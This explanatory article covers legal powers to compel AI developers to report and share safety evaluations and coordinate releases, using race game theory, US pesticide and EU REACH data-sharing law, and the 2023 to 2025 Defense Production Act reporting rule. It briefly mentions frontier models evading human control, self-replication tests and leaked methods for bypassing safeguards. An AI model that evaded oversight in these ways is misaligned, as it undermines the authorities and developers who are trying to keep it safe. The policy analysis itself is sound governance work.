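# Powers to compel AI developers to share safety data and coordinate deployment

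## What such powers are and why voluntary cooperation may fall short

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They know more than anyone else about what these models can do and how their safeguards fail, and governments and competitors mostly depend on what the companies choose to tell them. Powers to compel AI developers are legal powers, backed by sanctions, that let a public authority demand safety information from a developer, order the developer to share it with competitors, or make developers stop or restrict the release of their models or change its timing.

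The alternative to such powers is voluntary cooperation. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed with several governments to cooperate on testing advanced models before and after release. Early the next year the British Labour Party, then in opposition, proposed to turn that agreement into a legal duty to share test results with officials, as the trade outlet Computing reported in *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that in September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic called for slower development and the heads of rival firms backed him. Whether companies can keep to a slower pace without a law requiring it depends on what would lead them to abandon it.

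### Frontier models, safety evaluations and internal deployment

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can be used for many different tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term frontier model for a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The definition includes models that only might have such capabilities, which matters because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. Lawmakers who want to act earlier need something they can measure in advance, and they usually choose the amount of computation used in training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for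 AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and put OpenAI's GPT-4 at a fifth of that.

Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how reliably it stays under control. Developers, government institutes and outside specialists all run them. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which skilled people try to draw out the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the methods were new and relied heavily on the tester's judgement. They also noted that users keep discovering abilities in a model long after its release, so passing an evaluation is evidence of safety but falls well short of proof.

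Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from a public release. Employees may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model edit the company's code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. Outsiders can follow a public release through traces such as user reports and press coverage, but internal use leaves none. Regulators therefore need information to know which companies to ask, but can get that information only by asking.

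How much a law covers depends on how it defines internal deployment. Kwon and Casper limit the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can also buy it, because a public model that also writes training code for its successor poses the same internal risk. Existing legal texts may already cover such internal use, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word "deploy" in them could in most cases be read more broadly than "public release".

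### Four things an authority can compel

Suppose a developer discovers that a few lines of text switch off the safeguards of its newest model. Disclosure to the regulator requires the developer to report the weakness and the related test results to a public authority. Sharing between developers requires that the finding also reach competitors, directly or through the authority, so that they can check their own models. A suspension order legally requires this one developer to stop or restrict the development, release or use of the model, for instance until it has a fix. Coordinated deployment binds several companies at once. An authority that suspects the same weakness in every current model could forbid all of them to release a new one before a common date, or before each has passed the same test.

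The burden on a company varies considerably between these powers. A confidential report takes staff time and exposes the company to awkward questions. Sharing with competitors can give away work that the company paid for. A suspension order costs revenue and, because it binds only one developer, may send customers to its rivals. Coordinated deployment spreads the loss more evenly, but it requires competitors to coordinate their actions, which competition law is meant to discourage.

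Early proposals concentrated on reporting and permission. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They wanted safety standards and a duty to register and report, so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To enforce these rules, they considered a supervisory authority with the power to fine and, as a stronger measure, licensing. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a medicine before sale. They also considered a licence to develop one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models internally first. They compared this to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States. They thought licensing excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved it for cases where evidence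 pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

A year later Belfield described how such duties might tighten in stages. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, describe how they protect the model against theft, report large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Notification could later become a requirement for prior approval of the run, and sharing test results could become what he called release gate regulation, under which a regulator decides whether a model may be released. As an incentive, governments would let only compliant companies accumulate the advanced chips that such training needs. Each developer would owe all four duties to the state, and its rivals would not learn from them whether it is holding back.

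### Two developers who can wait or release

Suppose two equally strong developers each have a finished model and must decide whether to release it now or wait some months for safety tests. If both wait, each gets 8. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 10. If both release, each gets 4. These payoffs include everything the developer cares about, including its own losses if something goes wrong. The table shows the payoffs for one developer; the other faces the same numbers.

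| Developer's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for tests | 8 | 2 |
| Release now | 10 | 4 |
| Release now, with a penalty of 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Release now, if releasing alone is worth only 7 | 7 | 4 |

A developer gets 10 by releasing and 8 by waiting if its rival waits, and 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting if its rival releases. Releasing is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so in game theory terms it dominates waiting. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both developers release and each gets 4, half of what it would have had if both had waited. Promising to wait does not help, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains 2 by breaking its own.

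If an authority now imposes a penalty of 3 on any early release, releasing brings 7 against a rival that waits and 1 against a rival that releases, while waiting still brings 8 and 2. Waiting is then better whatever the rival does, so both developers wait and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 2 would have the same effect, provided that the authority detects every early release. If it detects only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 4. Few developers could hide a public release, but banned internal use is easier to hide, and a penalty for it would deter little until the authority also had the power to inspect what developers do internally. The penalty must also apply when both developers release. If it applied only to a developer that released alone, two developers that each expected the other to release would still do so, because releasing would bring 4 and waiting only 2.

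Joint waiting would be stable without a penalty if one number in the original example were different. Releasing alone might be worth 7 if customers paid more for tested products or the developer itself feared an accident. A developer whose rival waits would then prefer to wait, which is worth 8. However, joint release would also be stable, since a developer whose rival releases would still get 4 by releasing and only 2 by waiting.

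If a developer assigns probability *p* to its rival waiting, then waiting is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and releasing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so waiting is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. A developer that thinks the chances are even will release, although both would prefer that both wait. Evidence that raises *p* above two thirds changes its decision. If releasing alone is worth 10 instead of 7, releasing is better by 2 at every value of *p*, so the developer will release however confident it is that its rival will wait.

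Game theorists call the situation with 7 a Stag Hunt or an assurance game. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), people defect in a Stag Hunt out of fear that their partner will, and in a prisoner's dilemma out of both fear and greed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not vice versa. The penalty of 3, for example, makes waiting dominant in both versions. This is a serious argument for coercion when an authority cannot tell which situation it faces, but it is also why a government may impose sanctions where an inspector's report would have been enough.

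### Conflict of interest or lack of assurance

Cooperation needs sanctions when developers' interests conflict with each other's or with the public's, and information when developers want the same outcome but are unsure what the others will do. The cases in the following sections test this distinction.

A model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests when each situation arises. In it, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard λ summarizes how dangerous racing is. Pacing means deliberately developing slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and it cannot last when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between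 that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains stable but unconditional racing does not.

In one of the paper's worked cases, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 on the paper's scale, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately, so it races. This is the assurance problem in a more complex setting. Earlier, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argued that a race between states to build superintelligence has the same structure, because superintelligence would be so dangerous to whoever won the race.

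The case for voluntary restraint is weaker when the hazard is low, because the firms then earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Better information about each other gives them no reason to slow down. The model includes only the firms' own lost profits. If a disaster would also ruin many other people, the public may want a slower pace than either firm does, which puts the industry's interests in conflict with everyone else's. A law can address that conflict even when both firms prefer to race, which an agreement between them cannot do.

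Secrecy makes pacing harder even when both firms want it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between the moment a firm builds a capability and the moment its rival sees it. A firm can race unnoticed for the length of the lag, and with *g* at one half, a one-year lag gives it a lead worth half a year of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough, which gives them a reason to let an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. The result depends on strong assumptions: there are only two firms, they agree on how dangerous racing is, and nothing they do speeds up safety research. Real developers disagree about the danger, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect such disagreement to make cooperation harder, because a cautious company has to fear a rival that sees little danger. Shared test results could narrow that disagreement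 as well as build trust.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. They had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 percent. Players who fell behind also took more risks.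 Paired volunteers are very different from companies with boards and investors, and unplanned findings need to be replicated. Still, the pattern looks more like fear of the other side than a calculation of expected losses, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that a heavier penalty always produces more caution.

Public disclosure can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal research, competitors may feel they must speed up their own. They suggest sending such details to regulators, or to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. This protects against a race, but a confidential report gives competitors no assurance unless the regulator at least confirms that the developer is keeping its commitment. Developers also won't always volunteer the information, because they want to protect trade secrets and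 avoid embarrassment, so an authority may have to compel disclosure even when it doesn't need to compel anyone to wait.

### The case against compulsion

An authority with the power to compel AI developers may know less than the companies it commands. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield note that regulators who cannot measure a model's risk may be too strict or too lax, and a mistaken order binds every company it covers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that in some short races, sanctions imposed without regard to circumstances reduce social welfare by suppressing useful innovation. A regulator short of expertise may also come to depend on the firms it supervises. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, warn of such capture and of rules that entrench incumbents. Compulsion can also reduce the amount of safety information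 that exists, because an engineer has a reason not to write a frank memo that could lead to a suspension order, and her employer has a reason not to run the test. And a government that can halt a model on grounds of danger can use the same power to punish a company that has criticised it or to help a competitor it prefers, citing confidential evidence that outsiders cannot check.

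## Pesticides and chemicals: making competitors share safety studies

Pesticide makers in the United States and chemical companies in the European Union have to let competitors use their safety studies. The American rules date from 1972 and the European ones from 2006. In both systems the competitor pays, and much of the conflict has been about how much and for what.

### How a later applicant uses a rival's studies

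Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without registering it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires applicants to submit research on the product's effects on health and the environment. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) allows a later applicant to cite a rival's studies instead of repeating them. The EPA consults the copies already in its files, so the later applicant can rely on the results without ever seeing the studies.

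*Registration of pesticides*, in the U.S. Code, sets two periods with different starting points. For a new active ingredient, the company that submitted the studies has exclusive use of them for ten years from the date the EPA first registers the pesticide. During that time, a rival needs written permission to rely on them. The compensation period lasts fifteen years and starts earlier, on the day the company submitted the studies. Once exclusive use ends, a rival may cite a study without permission for the rest of the fifteen years if it first offers to pay. After that, it may cite the study without offering to pay. Companies can extend the exclusive period by up to three years by registering extra minor uses, such as on crops that few farmers grow. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), each additional year requires three such uses.

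For example, a company might submit its studies of a new weedkiller in January 2010 and obtain registration in January 2012. It has exclusive use of the studies until January 2022, and from then until January 2025 rivals must offer to pay to cite them. In March 2022 a generic manufacturer applies to register a product with the same active ingredient. It cites the studies, sends the first company an offer to pay, and gives the EPA the offer and proof of delivery. If after 90 days the two companies haven't agreed on a price or a way to set one, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a government agency, to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator's decision binds both companies, and they split the fee. The EPA may not delay the registration in the meantime, so the generic product can go on sale before the price is settled. A manufacturer that waited until February 2025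 to apply could cite the 2010 studies without paying.

The sanctions are part of the registration system, so the EPA doesn't have to sue anyone or prove any damage. If the first company refuses to negotiate or arbitrate, or ignores the award, it loses its right to payment. If the generic manufacturer does the same, the EPA must reject its application or cancel its registration, after giving it fifteen days to respond.

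FIFRA also covers studies that nobody has done yet. When the EPA decides that it needs more data to keep a pesticide on the market, it notifies every company that has registered the pesticide, and each has ninety days to show that it is taking steps to obtain the data. The companies may run one study together or split the cost, and those that pay may examine and rely on the results. If they cannot agree on terms within sixty days of announcing a joint study, any of them can start arbitration. The EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does nothing, so waiting for competitors to do the testing is risky.

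### The first version stalled over trade secrets

The system took several years to work. Under the 1972 law the companies negotiated the payment, and the EPA set it if they couldn't agree, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985). But a company could designate its data as trade secrets, and the EPA could not then use them for a rival's application without the company's consent. The law didn't define a trade secret. The EPA took the term to mean mainly formulas and manufacturing processes, but the companies that owned the data won court rulings that it could include health and safety studies. Cataloguing data slowed the agency down, and new registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report. The agency also lacked the expertise to price a study.

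In 1978 Congress ended the trade secret exemption for health, safety and environmental data, gave the owners of new data ten years of exclusive use, and had arbitrators, rather than the EPA, set the payment for using data. The large manufacturers had worked out the arbitration plan with trade groups for the later applicants, whose registrations the lawsuits had blocked since 1972. By then both sides had a reason to settle, because the manufacturers would keep their right to payment and their smaller competitors could register products before the amount they owed was set.

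The 1978 law also let members of the public obtain most health and safety data on request. It kept manufacturing and quality control processes confidential unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. And it barred the agency from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

### When compelled use is a taking of property

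Monsanto, an American chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it had submitted. It argued that the government was taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows only for public use and with just compensation. A federal trial court agreed, found that the rules would let rivals benefit at Monsanto's expense, and barred the EPA from applying them.

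The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). The justices accepted Monsanto's first point, that its trade secrets were property under the Fifth Amendment, because the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, treated them as property. A trade secret is valuable because others can't use it, so an agency that lets a rival use it can destroy that value even though the owner still has its copy. Whether this amounted to a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

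| When Monsanto submitted the data | What pesticide law promised at the time | Is use for a rival, or disclosure, a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if it breaks the promise and compensation falls short |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for new ingredients, with disclosure and later use by rivals permitted | No |

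Data from the middle period also had to be trade secrets under Missouri law, and Monsanto had to have designated them as such when it submitted them. If an arbitrator then awarded less than the data had lost in market value, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the difference, but it could not stop the EPA from using the data, even though the government had promised to keep them secret.

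Monsanto lost its claim over data submitted after 1978 because it knew the terms and chose to submit its studies in return for permission to sell. It could instead have kept its data secret and sold its pesticides only abroad. The Court added that the terms must be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. It accepted two such interests, sparing companies the cost of repeating research and making it easier for competitors to enter the market, even though those competitors gained most directly.

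The Court noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the 1978 amendments. This is evidence against the fear that companies stop investing once they have to share, but it covers only one company over a few years, and that company had ten years of exclusivity for its new products.

All eight justices who took part agreed about the data submitted after 1978, but Justice O'Connor dissented on the data submitted before 1972. At that time a general federal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, already made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. She saw no reason why a company should have expected less secrecy under that statute than under the 1972 pesticide law, which mostly carried no penalty. The majority answered that the Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee confidentiality and that the industry had long been a subject of public concern.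 Her objection is a good one, and the outcome is a warning to companies in any closely watched industry that hand over data without a specific promise of confidentiality.

### Who sets the price

A year later, thirteen large pesticide companies challenged the arbitration system in the Union Carbide case. The Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure, but FIFRA let courts overturn an arbitrator's award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. One of the companies, Stauffer, had already arbitrated with PPG Industries over two pesticide ingredients. The arbitration took many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript, and Stauffer claimed the award was about $50 million too low.

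The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the system, reasoning that FIFRA itself had created the right to payment as part of a programme to protect public health, and that the later applicants had agreed to arbitration by applying. Congress could have charged them a fee and paid the data's owners out of public funds. Letting the companies agree on the amount, with an arbitrator to decide if they could not, achieved the same result in one step. The Court also considered what it called the near disaster of the 1972 scheme and the danger to public health of further delay.

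The justices left open whether the law gave arbitrators too little guidance on calculating the payment. When the law journal article *Determining Compensation for …* (1986) reviewed the scheme, arbitrators had issued only two decisions, and neither had settled the standard. It was also unclear whether the data's owner could enforce an award in court. In 2002, thirty years after Congress first required payment, a federal district court ruled in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* that the owner could.

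### Joint registration in the European Union

Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), companies that register the same substance do so jointly and exchange data through a substance information exchange forum. The duty to share is strictest for tests on vertebrate animals, because the law is meant to prevent companies from repeating them. This gives the owner of an existing study more bargaining power. A newcomer that could run its own test would never pay more than the test costs, but one that may not repeat it could be charged as much as access to the European market is worth. Both sides must therefore make every effort to share costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, as the European Chemicals Agency set out in a decision (ECHA, 2017).

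For years companies disagreed about what those words required. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell complained that a lack of transparency and of guidance from ECHA had harmed the programme. Newcomers usually bought a "letter of access" to the joint registration. Complaints to ECHA included prices without a cost breakdown, prices set without regard to the quantity a company handled, and unexplained yearly increases.

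The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) made the rule more specific. Newcomers can demand a breakdown of the study and administrative costs behind the price, as the trade outlet AgroPages reported in *EU clarifies REACH data-sharing principles* (2016). They pay only for information they themselves must submit. According to the law firm Steptoe, in *EU Commission Publishes REACH Data Sharing Regulation*, the formula for sharing costs must apply to all registrants, including latecomers, and companies must keep yearly cost records for at least twelve years after they submit a study. Companies that cannot agree on a formula pay equal shares.

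When talks fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA. ECHA's *Submit a dispute claim* explains that the newcomer files its correspondence with the data owner to prove that it tried to reach an agreement. ECHA then asks the owner for its own evidence, and if none arrives by the deadline, it decides on the newcomer's file alone. Officials judge how the two sides negotiated, and the newcomer must have been constructive, explored every option and genuinely wanted a deal. ECHA says that working out these criteria was a significant challenge. If the newcomer passes, ECHA can let it refer to the studies and so register without the owner's consent.

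ECHA reached opposite results in two disputes from 2018. In one, it took 103 days to decide that the newcomer had made every effort and that the owner could have done more. In the other, it took 164 days and rejected the claims because the newcomer had not tried hard enough. Both losing parties appealed. The earliest outcomes were also mixed. In five decisions dated between October 11 and November 22, 2010, ECHA ruled for the newcomer twice, ruled against it twice, and found one claim inadmissible.

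A newcomer that wins a dispute gains little if it then doesn't pay. ECHA listed four decisions in favour of newcomers between February and September 2022, but closed two of the cases without granting permission because the newcomer had sent no proof of payment or the dispute was otherwise withdrawn.

There have been few formal disputes. *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions*, a report on the legal news site Lexgo, counted 27, of which 25 were under REACH and two under the separate law on biocides, though more followed. The low number may mean that most companies reach an agreement, or that small companies pay an inflated price because a dispute would cost them more, or give up on the market. A count of decisions cannot distinguish these cases.

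### Four firms and one study

Four firms, A, B, C and D, might each need a €400,000 animal study to register the same substance. If each ran its own, they would spend €1.6 million in total and use four sets of animals. The table shows what each firm ends up paying if A, B and C share one study and D joins two years later.

| Situation | A, B and C each pay | D pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before D joins | €133,333 | – |
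| D joins and pays an equal share | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| D joins and pays nothing | €133,333 | €0 |
| D joins but does not need the study | €133,333 | €0 |

When D pays its share of €100,000, the other three get €33,333 back each. If latecomers could join for free, D would save €100,000 by waiting, but A, B and C could also decide to wait, and then there would be no study. Equal sharing removes most of the reward for free riding, but D has still kept its €100,000 for two years and avoided the risk of paying for a study that shows the substance is too dangerous to sell. Data owners have asked for a premium to cover that risk, and in at least one dispute listed by ECHA, the complaint was that the premium was unjustified.

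The breakdown matters because D has few other ways to check the price. If A, B and C offer a letter of access for €180,000 without explanation, D cannot tell whether the extra €80,000 covers administration or was added because they think D will pay it.

Arguably, D's payment should also reflect what the study is worth to it. If the study gets D onto the market a year sooner and that year brings €1 million in profit, A could reasonably ask for far more than a quarter of the cost. A higher payment would reward the firm that tested first, but it would also make entry more expensive and give the parties D's expected profits to argue about. REACH avoids these problems by tying the payment to cost, while the first FIFRA arbitrators had no settled rule on whether to use cost or value.

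### The comparison with AI

PPG could rely on Stauffer's research because both sold pesticides with the same active ingredients, which behave the same way whoever makes them. An AI safety evaluation covers one company's model, and usually one version of it, so a rival cannot cite the results to show that its own model is safe. The right to cite another company's studies is the main benefit that FIFRA and REACH give competitors, but it would be nearly useless to an AI developer and would prevent few duplicate tests.

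Some findings do apply to more than one model, such as a weakness that rivals' safeguards share, and a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons works on any model. Developers would have to see this information to benefit from it, so the better precedent is the EPA's rule on missing data, which lets companies that split the cost of a new study examine the results. A shared test would also stay useful longer than any one model's score, at least until models become so capable that it needs replacing.

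A second difference is how long results stay useful. A toxicity study can support registrations for decades, but an evaluation loses much of its value once the developer changes the model, which often happens within months. Ten years of exclusive use would outlast the usefulness of almost any result, and even ninety days of negotiation is a long time if the weakness being reported is in a product that millions of people are using. FIFRA at least separates use from payment. A similar rule for AI would let an authority pass on a warning immediately and have an arbitrator set the payment later. The European sequence, in which the agency first examines the negotiations and then makes permission depend on payment, would be too slow.

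The EPA also publishes guidelines on the kinds of data it wants, so it is fairly clear what a study has to show. AI evaluations still leave much to the tester's judgement. Chemical companies already argue before ECHA about whether their substances are the same, and it would be considerably harder to decide whether two AI models are similar enough for a finding about one to apply to the other.

Evaluation results can also reveal more than a toxicity study does, including what an unreleased model can do or exactly how to get past its safeguards. A leak of those bypass methods would help attackers as well as competitors. In a footnote to the Monsanto decision, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a company has no claim if published data show that its product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, because the company has lost sales, not a trade secret. It may have a claim if rivals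 use the data to improve their own technology. By that reasoning, a developer could hardly demand compensation because buyers learned that its safeguards fail, but it might if the same report allowed competitors to copy its training methods.

The decision is also relevant to test results that developers hand over voluntarily. A government that accepts them under a legal guarantee of secrecy and later passes them to competitors might have to pay compensation, as the EPA might have for the data from 1972 to 1978. Announcing the terms in advance would reduce that risk. But Monsanto received the right to sell in return for its data, and the EPA could cancel a registration if a company broke the rules. Where a developer needs no permission to release a model, it gets nothing in return for its data, and the authority can't punish violations by withdrawing permission. A sharing law would then need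 other sanctions, such as fines, and would stand on weaker constitutional ground than FIFRA.

Payment would also matter more in AI. A pesticide company has to test in order to sell, whatever its rivals later pay. An AI developer that can choose how much to test will test less if competitors get every result for less than it cost to produce. So a duty to share evaluations needs either a duty to carry them out or a price high enough to make testing worthwhile.

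## The Defense Production Act reporting requirement, 2023 to 2025

Unlike pesticide makers, American AI developers did not have to register in 2023, so President Joe Biden needed another law to compel them to report safety data. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

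### What developers had to report

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how they secured the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

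The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on four dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not expressly require companies to run such tests. A company did not have to wait for an answer before it trained or released a model, and its competitors did not learn what it had reported.

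The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and computing power, which could show the government where a large training run was possible even if no developer had announced one.

The order set interim thresholds for both duties. The Commerce Department later proposed changing some of them in a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024).

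| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | More than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |
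| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, in one or more data centres |

A cluster with a capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would reach the biological threshold, which is a thousand times lower, in less than 17 minutes. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so both times would be longer, but the ratio would be the same. The lower threshold could cover specialised models that a university laboratory might afford to train, while Commerce said in September 2024 that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

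In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. These thresholds are crude because they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities, but a company can calculate the number in advance.

### The survey power

Commerce relied on a section of the Act that lets the president gather information from industry. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, authorises him to demand reports and records from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence clarifying that he may also use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents had delegated the power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry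 and Security regularly surveys industries on matters such as employment, supply chains and research spending.

Before the government uses the section's power, a competent authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for frontier models in 2023 because no agency was collecting this information.

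Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The possible prison sentence matters more to the executives deciding whether to refuse. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored the order could be punished for contempt.

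Companies can ask for confidential treatment of what they submit. Officials may not then disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence, and an official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report. This protects trade secrets but makes the section a poor basis for sharing between developers, because the president would have to make that determination before passing one company's test results to its rivals. The company might then claim compensation, as Monsanto could for some of its pesticide data, although the promise of confidentiality is weaker here because of the exception for national defence.

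### One survey and a proposed timetable

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It later confirmed that it had collected information in response to the order, but did not say which companies had answered or what they had reported. The government therefore compelled disclosure at least once, though outsiders cannot tell how complete the answers were or whether any official acted on them.

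The proposed rule of September 11, 2024 would have turned this single survey into a quarterly reporting duty. Companies would have notified the bureau by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 of every large training run or cluster they planned for the following six months. The bureau would have replied with detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

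A developer planning to start a large run in September 2025 would have had to notify the bureau by April 15, so the bureau could have learned about the planned security measures before training began. Test results, however, might not have reached the bureau until after a model's release. If a developer finished a model in late April and released it in June, its next notification would have been due on July 15, and its answers to the questions that followed could have arrived in August. An earlier round of questions might have covered the model, but probably before there were any results to report. The proposal did not make release depend on a report.

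The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for what the bureau called "well-resourced technology companies".

The proposal added a fourth topic to the three in the order, covering other information about the safety and reliability of models and any activities or risks of concern to national security. It also allowed the bureau to ask about matters outside these four topics. A company could therefore estimate how often it would have to report, but not how much information the bureau might eventually request.

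### Whether the Act covered AI oversight

Critics objected that Biden had stretched a law about defence production to cover the routine supervision of a civilian industry. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that he relied on a "Cold War–era law" for testing and reporting requirements. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention as the definition of national defence has widened. He is mainly concerned with subsidies for favoured industries, which affect markets much more than a reporting requirement does, but his argument explains why opponents would resist even a modest extension of the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), recent administrations of both parties have used the Act for purposes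 including medical supplies, clean energy and natural gas.

The text of the survey section strengthens the objection. It allows the president to collect the information he needs to administer the Act, which is about whether industry can supply what the country needs for its defence. A count of computing clusters fits that purpose, but it is harder to see why production planning requires a developer's tests of whether its chatbot helps terrorists make a pathogen. The term "industry study" also suggests an inquiry with an end, whereas the proposed reports would have continued for as long as a company trained large models. If every product that the armed forces might buy belongs to the defence industrial base, a president could impose permanent reporting requirements on almost any industry without a vote in Congress.

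Commerce answered that defence manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, equipment that intercepts signals, and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore had to know whether American companies were building enough suitable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use, where an accident could kill people. The government also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who might use them. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and the survey section leaves much to the president's discretion. Commerce planned to send its questions under an existing approval for industrial surveys, as it would for any other industry.

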